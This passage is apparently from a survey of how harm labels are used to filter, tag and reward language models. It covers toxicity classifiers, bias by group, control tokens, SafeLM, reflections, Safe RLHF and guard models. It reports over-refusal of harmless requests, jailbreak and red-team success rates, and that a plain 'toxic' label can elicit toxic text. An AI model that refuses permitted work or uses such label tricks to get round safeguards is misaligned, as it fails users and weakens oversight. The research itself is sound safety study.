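| Hate and violence | a history of riots | a call for racial hatred |
| Ideological harm | a study of conspiracy theories | health disinformation |
| Sexual content | sexual health advice | graphic exploitation |
| Illegal activities | a lesson in ethical hacking | a guide to fraud |
| Self-harm | a recovery programme | praise for suicide methods |

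Two experts labelled 491 web pages and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, much higher than the usual figures for toxicity. They were experienced specialists who discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines, which probably helped. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, which applied the three labels to 3 million pages:

| Collection | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
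| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Developers made C4 and FineWeb from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web. A filter that couldn't distinguish discussion from harm would delete up to 8.9% of C4, and about three quarters of the deleted pages would only discuss a harm. The choice of labeller matters even more. Longpre and colleagues lost 24% of C4 when they removed everything that Perspective scored above 0.5, more than ten times the share that GPT-4o labelled toxic. Their version of C4 had not been through the word-list filter, which explains some of the gap but surely not most of it.

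The figures also suggest that C4's word list mainly catches sexual content. Toxic sexual content makes up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while hate and violence make up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4, so the list clearly didn't remove much hate. C4 also went through other filters, which may account for some of the fall in sexual content.

Programs still have difficulty distinguishing harmful text from text that discusses harm. Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on GPT-4o's labels. When measured against GPT-4o's labels, its F1 was 0.85 for toxic pages overall but only 0.51 for hate and violence. Many of the false alarms were news reports quoting hateful remarks, the kind of page the "topical" label was meant to protect. The labeling instructions also worked poorly with other models. On the experts' pages, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.83 and Gemini 2 Flash 0.64, while a version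 of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3% of the toxic pages. The researchers had tuned the instructions to GPT-4o, so a developer using another model couldn't expect the same labels.

Mendu and colleagues had not yet trained a language model on text filtered this way. Keeping the topical pages should help a model recognise and discuss harm, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Which groups the filters flag

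Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, checked whether filters treat text about different groups equally. They took sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin and ran them through four filters used on training data:

- the list of sexual words that the makers of C4 used
- a list of slurs called Hatebase
- the toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training collection, which learned from Jigsaw's labels
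- HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities

They also tested three guard models, which are language models that label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged:

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Western Europeans | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
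| Sexual word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

The word list and all three guard models flagged text about women more often than text about men, and text about transgender people more often than text about cisgender people. The other three filters showed little difference by gender, and Hatebase flagged text about transgender people slightly less often because its list lacks the relevant words. If a developer filters the training data with the word list and then adds a guard model, text about the same groups may be flagged at both steps.

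The rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated these rates from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the table doesn't mean that the word list would delete 99% of sentences about Central Americans. However, the numbers don't entirely fit that description, because the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the total would be at least 100%.

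A higher flag rate for one group also doesn't prove over-flagging. The web contains a lot of pornography about women, so some of the extra flags may be correct. A rate near 100% from a list of sexual words could mean that much of the Central American sample was sexual advertising. To tell whether the filter over-flags a group, human annotators would have to label enough sentences about each group to compare false-alarm rates.

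The systems also disagreed about what to flag. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. This is partly because their definitions differ. Among the sentences that had passed all four filters, about two thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and how a text represents people. The sexual word list agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard at about 0.50, better than either of them agreed with Llama Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard may therefore rely heavily on sexual vocabulary, although they would also agree with the list if they had correctly recognised sexual content.

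Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence on how to examine a wart by scraping off "a tiny bit of the rough skin". One student wanted to keep it because people with warts might need the information.

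Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a sentence that only one system flags is more likely to be a false alarm. The share of wrong flags in their sample, nearly nine in ten, therefore can't be applied to the web as a whole. Because toxic text is rare, a filter would produce many false alarms on a random sample too, but nobody can calculate how many from these figures. The students also judged single sentences, whereas training-data filters usually remove whole documents. The guard models were built for chatbot conversations.

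Two annotators are also too few to represent readers in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because they wanted to keep most of the sentences. Their reasons sometimes conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, including an advertisement for webcam performers, but marked 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad.

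## Keeping flagged text and marking it during pretraining

Longpre and colleagues found that deleting toxic text can leave a model worse at recognising it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) similarly argues that simple filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe input. Developers can instead keep the flagged text and mark it, so that the model learns to recognise such text and treat it as a separate category. Marking also wastes less data, because the model still learns the facts in a harmless page that was marked by mistake.

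### A control token before every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, marked text one sentence at a time. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, the open classifier built on Jigsaw's data, and put one of two control tokens before it, "good" or "bad". A comment on GitHub might then look like this:

| Control token | Sentence |
|---|---|
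| good | Thanks for uploading the new version. |
| bad | The mask sprite is beyond horrid. |
| good | I might have something that could do better. |

They called the method conditional training. Apart from the extra tokens, its loss is the ordinary pretraining loss:

L = −Σ log P(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th sentence and cᵢ is its control token. The model learns which sentences tend to follow each token. To generate text, the researchers start with the "good" token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero from then on. Otherwise the model could produce "bad" itself and continue with an insult.

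Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are insulting, and the classifier marks nine of them "bad", along with 11 harmless ones. The 80 sentences marked "good" then include one insult, so a model that has learned these frequencies will write insults 1.25% of the time when given the "good" label, instead of 10%. The same arithmetic applies to over-flagging. If 1% of harmless sentences mention gay people, and the classifier marks 60% of those "bad" but only 10% of the other harmless ones, such mentions make up about 0.45% of the harmless sentences marked "good". Given that label, the model will mention gay people less than half as often as its training data does. Unlike a model trained on filtered data, however, it has learned from all the sentences.

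Marking sentences worked substantially better than marking whole documents. Korbak and colleagues don't explain why, but several reasons are plausible. If a long document contains one insult, a single token at the top mislabels either the insult or dozens of harmless sentences. The token is also far from most of the words it describes. And Detoxify was trained on short comments, so it probably scores sentences more reliably than documents.

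"Bad" is a misleading name for the second category. A sentence was included if its Detoxify score was only about 0.00056, roughly a thousandth of the usual threshold of 0.5. Plenty of harmless sentences must score higher than that, so "good" meant something like "among the cleanest text available". The researchers chose the lower threshold by experiment. They also left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability, probably because it gave the model some practice with ordinary text.

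### Control tokens against the alternatives

The models had 124 million parameters, as many as the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Each generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt. On Detoxify's scale of 0 to 1, the average toxicity score of these texts was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenfold reduction. Detoxify both marked the training data and scored the output, so some of this improvement may not appear under other measures of toxicity.

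Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with several other ways of using the same scores. Their filter discarded the documents with the highest average toxicity and repeated the others, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering did well, but conditional training produced less toxic text and stayed closer to the output of GPT-3, a rough measure of general ability. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining, and the alternatives did worse.

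Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss for good sentences and reverses it for bad ones, where it rewards the model for every token it considers unlikely:

L = −Σ log P(tokens in good sentences) − α Σ log(1 − P(tokens in bad sentences))

The constant α sets the strength of the second part. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method when another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would elicit toxic text. The worst prompt it found produced an average toxicity of 0.96 in the ordinary model, 0.16 after conditional training and 0.008 after unlikelihood training. But the unlikelihood model was very poor at predicting last words. That isn't surprising, since a flagged sentence consists mostly of words like "the" and "you", and the loss lowers the probability of those words too.

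Korbak and colleagues also tested whether marking could begin later in pretraining. They trained models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and used control tokens only for the rest. Both models ended up more toxic than the one that had the tokens from the start, and the model that started at 90% was the more toxic of the two. This agrees with the weak result that Gehman and colleagues got by adding control tokens to a finished GPT-2. However, the models that started late also saw fewer marked sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more labels. Korbak and colleagues say that alignment is closely tied to how much feedback a model receives during training.

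These models are tiny by current standards. Researchers are still developing the approach under the name "conditional pretraining", for instance in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

### Labels in plain words

A model has to learn the meaning of a new control token from scratch, but the word "toxic" already appears in ordinary text. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote the label in English. They began some passages with a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". For comparison, they trained other models with a rough score in place of the sentence, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and others on data in which harmless passages replaced the toxic ones.

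"Toxic, Biased or Neutral: Passage Labels as Training Data for Language Models" split documents into 2,000-token passages and scored each with Perspective API. It labeled nine in ten passages scoring at least 0.5 as toxic and nine in ten scoring below 0.1 as non-toxic. It left passages with scores in between unlabeled, so about 65% of the data was unchanged.

Perspective has a limit of 501 characters, but a 2,000-token passage of English is about 8,000 characters long. If that limit already applied when NVIDIA's researchers scored the passages, more than nine tenths of each passage had no influence on its label.

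The labels worked all the same, at least by Perspective's measure. The researchers used the RealToxicityPrompts test and put the non-toxic label before each prompt. The table shows how far toxicity probability fell compared with ordinary pretraining:

| Method | Average of four smaller set-ups | 8.3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing toxic passages | 17% | 20% |
| Rough score as a label | 54% | – |
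| Label in plain words | 61% | 70% |

Most of the improvement disappeared when the prompt had no label, so the training had mainly taught the model to respond to the label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic label would likewise make the model write toxic text. A developer can strip special tokens from what users type, but can hardly ban ordinary words like "this is a toxic post".

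More exact labels reduced toxicity less. In the smallest set-up, labels that rounded Perspective's score to one of two values lowered toxicity probability by 36%, while labels that gave the score to two decimal places lowered it by 7%. Perhaps a score such as 0.67 was too rare for the model to learn what it meant, or the second decimal was mostly noise.

The study also complicates the earlier finding that filtering weakens detection. On four tests of recognising offensive text, the models trained with replaced passages improved by 2.5% and those trained with plain-word labels by 1.3%. Detection got worse, by 8%, only when the researchers removed whole documents without replacing them. That filter removed just 2.5% of the documents, which seems too few to cause so large a drop, so I would not rely much on the difference.

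Labels don't have to come from a toxicity classifier. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. When prompted with Wikipedia's address, the model produced text with an average Detoxify score several times lower than that of an ordinary model given no address. This method needs no definition of toxicity and no annotators. But an address describes a whole site, so it mislabels insults on a respectable site and kind replies on 4chan.

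### A scale of harm from 0 to 5

Toxicity is only one reason to mark a passage. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, marked text for harm in general while training SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their labels started with GPT-4o-mini, which scored a sample of web pages according to written instructions:

| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing unsafe |
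| 1 | mild profanity, a mention of alcohol |
| 2 | a sarcastic remark, a brief mention of politics or religion |
| 3 | stereotypes about a group, moderate violence |
| 4 | strong profanity, conspiracy theories, harmful medical advice |
| 5 | hate speech, violent threats, someone's private data |

A page gets the highest score that any part of it earns. This makes the lower half of the scale very inclusive, since an article that briefly mentions a church could get a 2.

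GPT-4o-mini was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used two cheaper labellers and kept the higher of their scores. The labellers were Qwen 2.5 7B, given the same instructions, and a small classifier trained on scored web pages and on toxic text from 4chan, ToxiGen and Jigsaw's comments. Together they flagged 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, and gave a score of 3 or higher to 75% of the pages it had scored 3 or higher. Llama Guard caught only 10% and 26% of these pages, respectively, though it uses a different definition of harm.

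Keeping the higher score catches more harmful pages but also produces more false alarms. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they cared most about keeping harmful text out of the safe category. The combined system's F1, averaged over the six scores, was 0.36. Some models they tried and rejected were even worse, including one that gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure".

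### A tag inside the text

Korbak and colleagues put their tokens before a sentence, but SafeLM inserts its harm tag at random positions within flagged text, covering 5% of its length. Safe text never contains the tag. In the researchers' tests, 5% worked better than 3% or 10%. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag shows how much the text so far resembles flagged text. Even in plainly harmful text, this probability should stay near 5%, because only about one token in 20 is a tag.

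SafeLM uses these probabilities when it writes. Beam search, a common way of generating text, keeps several unfinished versions and extends the most likely ones. Maini and colleagues added a step that discards the half of the candidates most likely to produce the tag next. Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is a complete", with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Result |
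|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 40% | 4.0% | discarded |
| stranger | 30% | 0.1% | kept |
| mystery | 20% | 0.2% | kept |
| mess | 10% | 0.9% | discarded |

If the program keeps one version, it continues with "stranger". The rule is a little crude because it always discards half of the candidates, even if all of them are harmless, and keeps the other half even if all of them are harmful.

### Training on only the safest text

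Maini and colleagues also had a language model rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain what is harmful about the content. A page about postcards of lynchings, for example, became a conversation between a parent and a child. Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles for what they call moral education.

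To see what each step contributed, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. All the models first had the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals, and complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems, and tested them again:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
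|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text was easier to misuse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Similarly, in the 4chan experiment, a model trained on some toxic text was easier to make polite. But the comparison by Maini and colleagues tests more than the removal of harmful text, because keeping only pages with a score of 0 also removes mild swearing, passing mentions of religion and anything the labellers overrated. The difference between the two models is five points, and the researchers don't report how much it would vary if they trained each model again.

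The rewritten pages, which contain much of the information that the filter had removed, improved the result by ten points. The refusals and the moral education improved it by another 14 points. These steps go well beyond labelling because they gave the model examples of the behaviour that scores well on the test. General ability hardly changed at any step up to that point, with average scores on nine standard tests between 42.7% and 43.5%.

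### Tagging early or late

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during instruction training. Attacks on that model succeeded about 30% of the time after it was fine-tuned on the mathematics problems, compared with about 8% for the model that had tags in pretraining. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning can't remove what a model learned earlier.

Comparing about 30% for late tagging with about 8% for early tagging probably exaggerates the importance of timing. The late-tagged model started from standard pretraining, while the 8% figure matches that of the complete recipe, which included rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. It is fairer to compare each model with the one that lacked only the tag. Late tagging lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, a reduction of roughly a quarter, while early tagging lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%, a reduction of 60%. Early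 tagging still looks better, but by a much smaller margin.

### A written reflection in place of the tag

A tag can show that something is wrong with a passage, but not what. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) replaced the tag with a short comment in the first person, written as if the future assistant were reading along. After a forum post that mocks a colleague's disability, the comment might be that mocking people for something they can't change denies them respect. A language model wrote the comments, which averaged 53 tokens, by following a constitution of 35 principles and citing the ones that applied.

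The researchers scored about 500 billion tokens of text with SafeLM's published classifier. They added reflections to every document with a score of at least 3 and to an equal amount of text with lower scores, about 10% of all documents. Each reflection appears at a random point in the document, after a special token that marks the assistant as the speaker. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection, but it can't use the reflection to predict the rest of the document, so it learns to continue a toxic post as it would have continued on the web.

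After conditional training, Korbak's model writes the kind of text that followed "good" in the training data. Minder's model instead writes as the character who commented on the text during training, and its answers follow the same token that introduced that character's reflections.

The four main models each had 3 billion parameters. The first was trained in the ordinary way, and the second was filtered so that it learned nothing from documents with scores of 3 or more. The third was trained with reflections throughout pretraining, and the fourth with reflections only in a final stage. All four then received the same fine-tuning on conversations, with answers in the style of the reflections.

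The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about what the constitution requires, and with dilemmas in which one option is risky, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of having reflections throughout:

| Test | Over ordinary training, 1.7B model | Over ordinary training, 3B model | Over late reflections, 3B model |
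|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions on the constitution | 6 | 18 | 14 |
| Avoiding the risky option | 2 | 18 | 19 |

The larger models also trained on five times as much text, so the growth could come from either model size or the extra text. Filtering gave no such improvement. The ordinary model did best on one kind of risk, resisting correction by humans.

All the models with reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) better than the ordinary and filtered models did, but late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues cite *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), by several of SafeLM's developers, for the finding that earlier interventions make models more robust, but their own results suggest that this depends on what the model has to withstand.

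Their results also differ from SafeLM's on how long the protection lasts. When they trained their finished models further on chemistry lessons, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%. SafeLM was pretrained on actual refusals and used its tag while generating text, which may be why it kept more of its protection after training on the mathematics problems.

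The fine-tuning also mattered a great deal. When the model with both early and late reflections was fine-tuned on ordinary answers instead of answers in the style of the reflections, jailbreaks succeeded 39% of the time instead of 12%, and most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. Reflections in pretraining seem to give the model a character that later training still has to bring out.

### When most of the "severe" labels are wrong

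Minder and colleagues checked the classifier by having Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, the most severe level. Claude also gave 2.7% of them a 5, but it gave 61% a 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were records of who owns a web address, lists of piracy keywords, advertising spam, source code and safety data sheets for chemicals. The classifier also overrated 85% of the documents it scored 3 and 98% of those it scored 4.

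This is partly because severe documents are very rare. The classifier gave 1.0% of documents a score of 5, so if 2.7% of those belonged there, they were about one document in 3,700. SafeLM's developers had also trained the classifier to miss as little harmful text as possible. The audit is limited because its labels also came from a model, Claude, and because it covered only documents with scores of 3 or more, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed. SafeLM itself used the higher of two scores on a different collection of text, but taking the higher score is unlikely to have made overrating less common.

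Training can work with such labels because the model learns from the difference between tagged and untagged text, which can be large even when most tags are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 4% of the rest. It flags 900 harmful documents and 39,960 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags are wrong. But if the tag fills 5% of every flagged document, a model that can tell harmful from harmless text will give the tag an average probability of 4.5% in harmful text and 0.2% in harmless text. SafeLM needs only this difference in rates because it generates text by comparing candidates with one another.

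This fails when the classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern, whereas random mistakes mostly weaken the signal. If the classifier flags most safety data sheets, the model will learn to predict the tag there almost as often as in a threat, and will avoid writing data sheets. The same would happen to harmless text in a dialect that the classifier flags too often.

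Reflections are less sensitive to the classifier, because the model that writes them reads the document. A safety data sheet wrongly scored 5 still gets a comment suited to a safety data sheet. The classifier only determines which documents get a comment, and half of the commented text is deliberately text classified as safe. In tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reflections on both flagged and safe documents worked better than reflections on either kind alone.

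The audit also weakens the comparison with filtering. If Claude's scores are right, at least six in ten of the documents excluded from the filtered model's training were below the filter's threshold of 3. A filter with better labels might have worked better, or at least excluded fewer documents needlessly.

The labels in the test also needed checking, because they rested on a single verdict from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about which options in the dilemmas were risky and why. Two reviews by a newer Claude model found only 42.8% of the labels correct, 40.4% borderline and 16.8% wrong. Minder and colleagues kept the dilemmas whose labels were judged correct, although the models ranked in the same order whichever set of dilemmas was used.

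### Refusing harmless requests

A model that has learned to associate many harmless pages with danger might also refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't. They report no loss of helpfulness in their results but acknowledge a modest loss in their introduction. Minder and colleagues later tested the published model on two other sets of harmless requests. It refused 33.2% of them, about twice as many as their own models of the same size, which refused 13.6% to 17.2%.

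Both results can be right. Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model that had ordinary pretraining and similar instruction training. If the instruction training caused the excessive refusals, both models would have refused too much and the comparison would have shown no difference. Minder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning SafeLM, as it was before instruction training, on their own conversations. It then refused only 17.3% of the harmless requests, but it also complied with more of the harmful ones.

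## Harm labels as rewards and as written policies

SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests point to a problem with rewarding a model's own answers. A refusal is nearly always safe, so rewarding only safety does little to discourage refusals. Researchers at Peking University therefore had annotators judge harm and helpfulness separately, and documented the steps from the labels to the finished model.

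### Two judgements of the same answer

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with questions that people had written to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often complied with such requests, answered each question several times. A team of more than 70 crowdworkers checked the question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, such as theft, self-harm and animal abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category.

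Ji and colleagues report 333,963 pairs in the larger version of the dataset, but they count a pair once for every person who labelled it. The dataset has 99,734 different pairs, with about three labels each, and 55% of the labels are "unsafe". Crowdworkers gave the same label 81.7% of the time. If that is the average agreement between two people, chance agreement would be about 51%, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. This is clearly higher than the agreement on hate speech in HateXplain. Instructions for shoplifting are probably easier to classify than an insult. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds, which could have raised agreement without making the labels acceptable to more people.

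The label applies to the question and answer together. A question about getting away with theft can be part of a safe pair if the answer explains the legal risks. This makes sense for a chatbot, which has to respond to harmful questions, but a developer could easily mistake the label for a judgement of the answer alone. Oesterling and colleagues found that annotators can also confuse the two.

In a second stage, annotators ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. Agreement was only 62.4% on helpfulness and 60.9% on harmlessness, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. Annotators apparently found it easier to decide whether an answer was harmful than to decide which of two answers was worse.

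Ranking helpfulness and safety separately still improved agreement between annotators. In the companion study, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. To give one verdict on a thorough answer to a dangerous question, an annotator must weigh its harm against its helpfulness, and people weigh these differently.

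### What a label adds to a comparison

Dai and colleagues trained two models on these judgements. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings to output a number R, which is higher for more helpful answers. A cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to output a number C, which is higher for more harmful answers. For two answers to the same question, of which annotators ranked the first as more harmful, the cost model's loss is

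L = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here s is +1 for an answer labeled "harmful" and −1 for an answer labeled "harmless". The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the second answer is labeled harmless but the cost model gives it C = 0.5. Its label term is −log σ(−0.5), or 0.97. If the answer were labeled harmful, the term would be −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. The label term is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with σ(0.5) = 0.62 as the estimated probability of harm.

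Now suppose the first answer is harmful, with C = 1.5. The comparison term is 0.31 and the first answer's label term is 0.20, so the total loss is 1.49. The model already ranks the two answers correctly, and most of the loss comes from the harmless answer having a positive cost. The comparison term can't correct this because it depends only on the difference between the costs, and would be the same if they were 10.5 and 11.5. The labels set the zero point, so that a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless.

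On test data, the sign of the cost matched the annotators' label for 95.6% of answers in the project's first round and for about 85% in the two later rounds. The model ranked only about 75% of answer pairs correctly, which isn't surprising given how often the annotators disagreed about them.

### A price for harm

The researchers wanted the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible while every answer had a cost of zero or less. Guaranteeing this for every possible answer was impractical, so they constrained the average instead:

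maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The constant d makes the limit stricter or looser. Training enforces the limit by scoring each answer R − λC, where λ is the weight given to harm. λ rises if the average C is above the limit and falls if it is below. A lower λ gives helpfulness more weight in the score.

For example, suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a more cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5, the first scores 2.5 and the second 1.5, so training favours the riskier answer. At λ = 2, the scores are 1 and 3, so it favours the cautious one. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even moderate values did worse than adjusting λ during training.

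After three rounds of this training, with new provocative questions added from the second round on, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

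These are large improvements, although Alpaca-7B had plenty of room to improve. The project's own crowdworkers also labelled the test answers, so the 2.5% measures harm by much the same standard that the model had trained on. The constraint covers only the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. Later methods address this weakness. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the safety limit holds, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

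A simpler design would train classifiers on the harm labels and use their scores as the cost. Ji and colleagues tried this with 14 classifiers, one for each category. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B, and the table shows how often it preferred the new model:

| Source of the harm signal | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model (rankings and labels) | 85.6% | 82.6% |
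| Highest of 14 classifier scores | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Average of 14 classifier scores | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One overall preference, no separate cost | 65.1% | 68.6% |

Labels alone made a rather poor reward. A classifier's score estimates how likely an answer is to be harmful but is a poor measure of how harmful it is, so a model that replaces a terrible answer with a merely bad one may get almost no extra reward. Averaging scores across categories made the reward worse, probably because an answer that falls into four categories isn't necessarily more harmful than one that falls into a single category.

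### Llama Guard

A guard model does a similar job to the cost model, but while a chatbot is in use rather than during training. In *Llama Guard*, Meta's Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) made one by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on labelled conversations. The dataset had 13,997 prompts, each with an answer, and the researchers kept a quarter of it for testing. Another Llama model wrote the answers, which included both compliant responses and refusals. Meta's own specialists in attacking models labelled every prompt and answer.

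Unlike the BeaverTails crowdworkers, they labeled the prompt and the answer separately. In the researchers' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it helps plan a crime.

Llama Guard's input is a list of six harm categories with descriptions, followed by the conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories that apply. Since "safe" or "unsafe" comes first, the probability of "unsafe" works like a classifier's score.

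The researchers wanted the model to follow whatever list of categories it received, so they varied the list during training. Sometimes they deleted categories that didn't apply to the conversation. Other times they deleted every category that did apply and changed the correct answer to "safe". Without the category for criminal planning, the advice to rob a zoo would become a training example of a safe answer. They also shuffled the numbering so that the model couldn't memorise it.

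Some categories had very few examples. There were 4,292 answers about criminal planning but only 96 about suicide and self-harm. If a user hinted at wanting to harm themselves, any answer without links to health resources was unsafe, even if it was supportive. A model can hardly learn such a specific rule well from a few dozen conversations, so it must rely largely on the written description.

### A third label for borderline cases

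Other companies' guard models and the datasets for testing them used different definitions of harm. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows that WildGuard, a guard model with two labels, matches one test set well but flags far too much on another. No model with a single boundary between safe and unsafe could do well on both.

Alibaba's Qwen Team therefore added a "controversial" label for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A strict platform can treat controversial text as unsafe and a lenient one can treat it as safe. The table shows F1 scores on user prompts for the version with 4 billion parameters:

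| Test set | Only two labels | Controversial treated as unsafe | Controversial treated as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Choosing the right setting raises scores by 12 to 16 points on three of these sets, so much of a guard model's apparent error may be disagreement over what counts as unsafe. The choice also affects comparisons between guard models. Stranisci and colleagues, for instance, counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe when they audited flag rates by group.

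However, the headline results overstate performance. For the largest version, the team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts, but this uses the better of the two settings for each test set. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older model, PolyGuard. To get the higher figure, a developer would have to know in advance which setting suits their policy.

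The new "controversial" label comes from disagreement between models, not between people. The team split its 1.19 million training examples into halves and trained two kinds of model on each half, changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one kind leaned towards the label "safe" and the other towards "unsafe". (The report contradicts itself about which proportions make a model strict.) The models trained on each half then labelled the other half, and any text on which they disagreed became controversial. This method finds text near a classifier's boundary. People will dispute some of this text, but some may only be unusual or badly written. Both models could also confidently give the same label to a text that sharply divides people.

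### Rewarding whatever the guard calls safe

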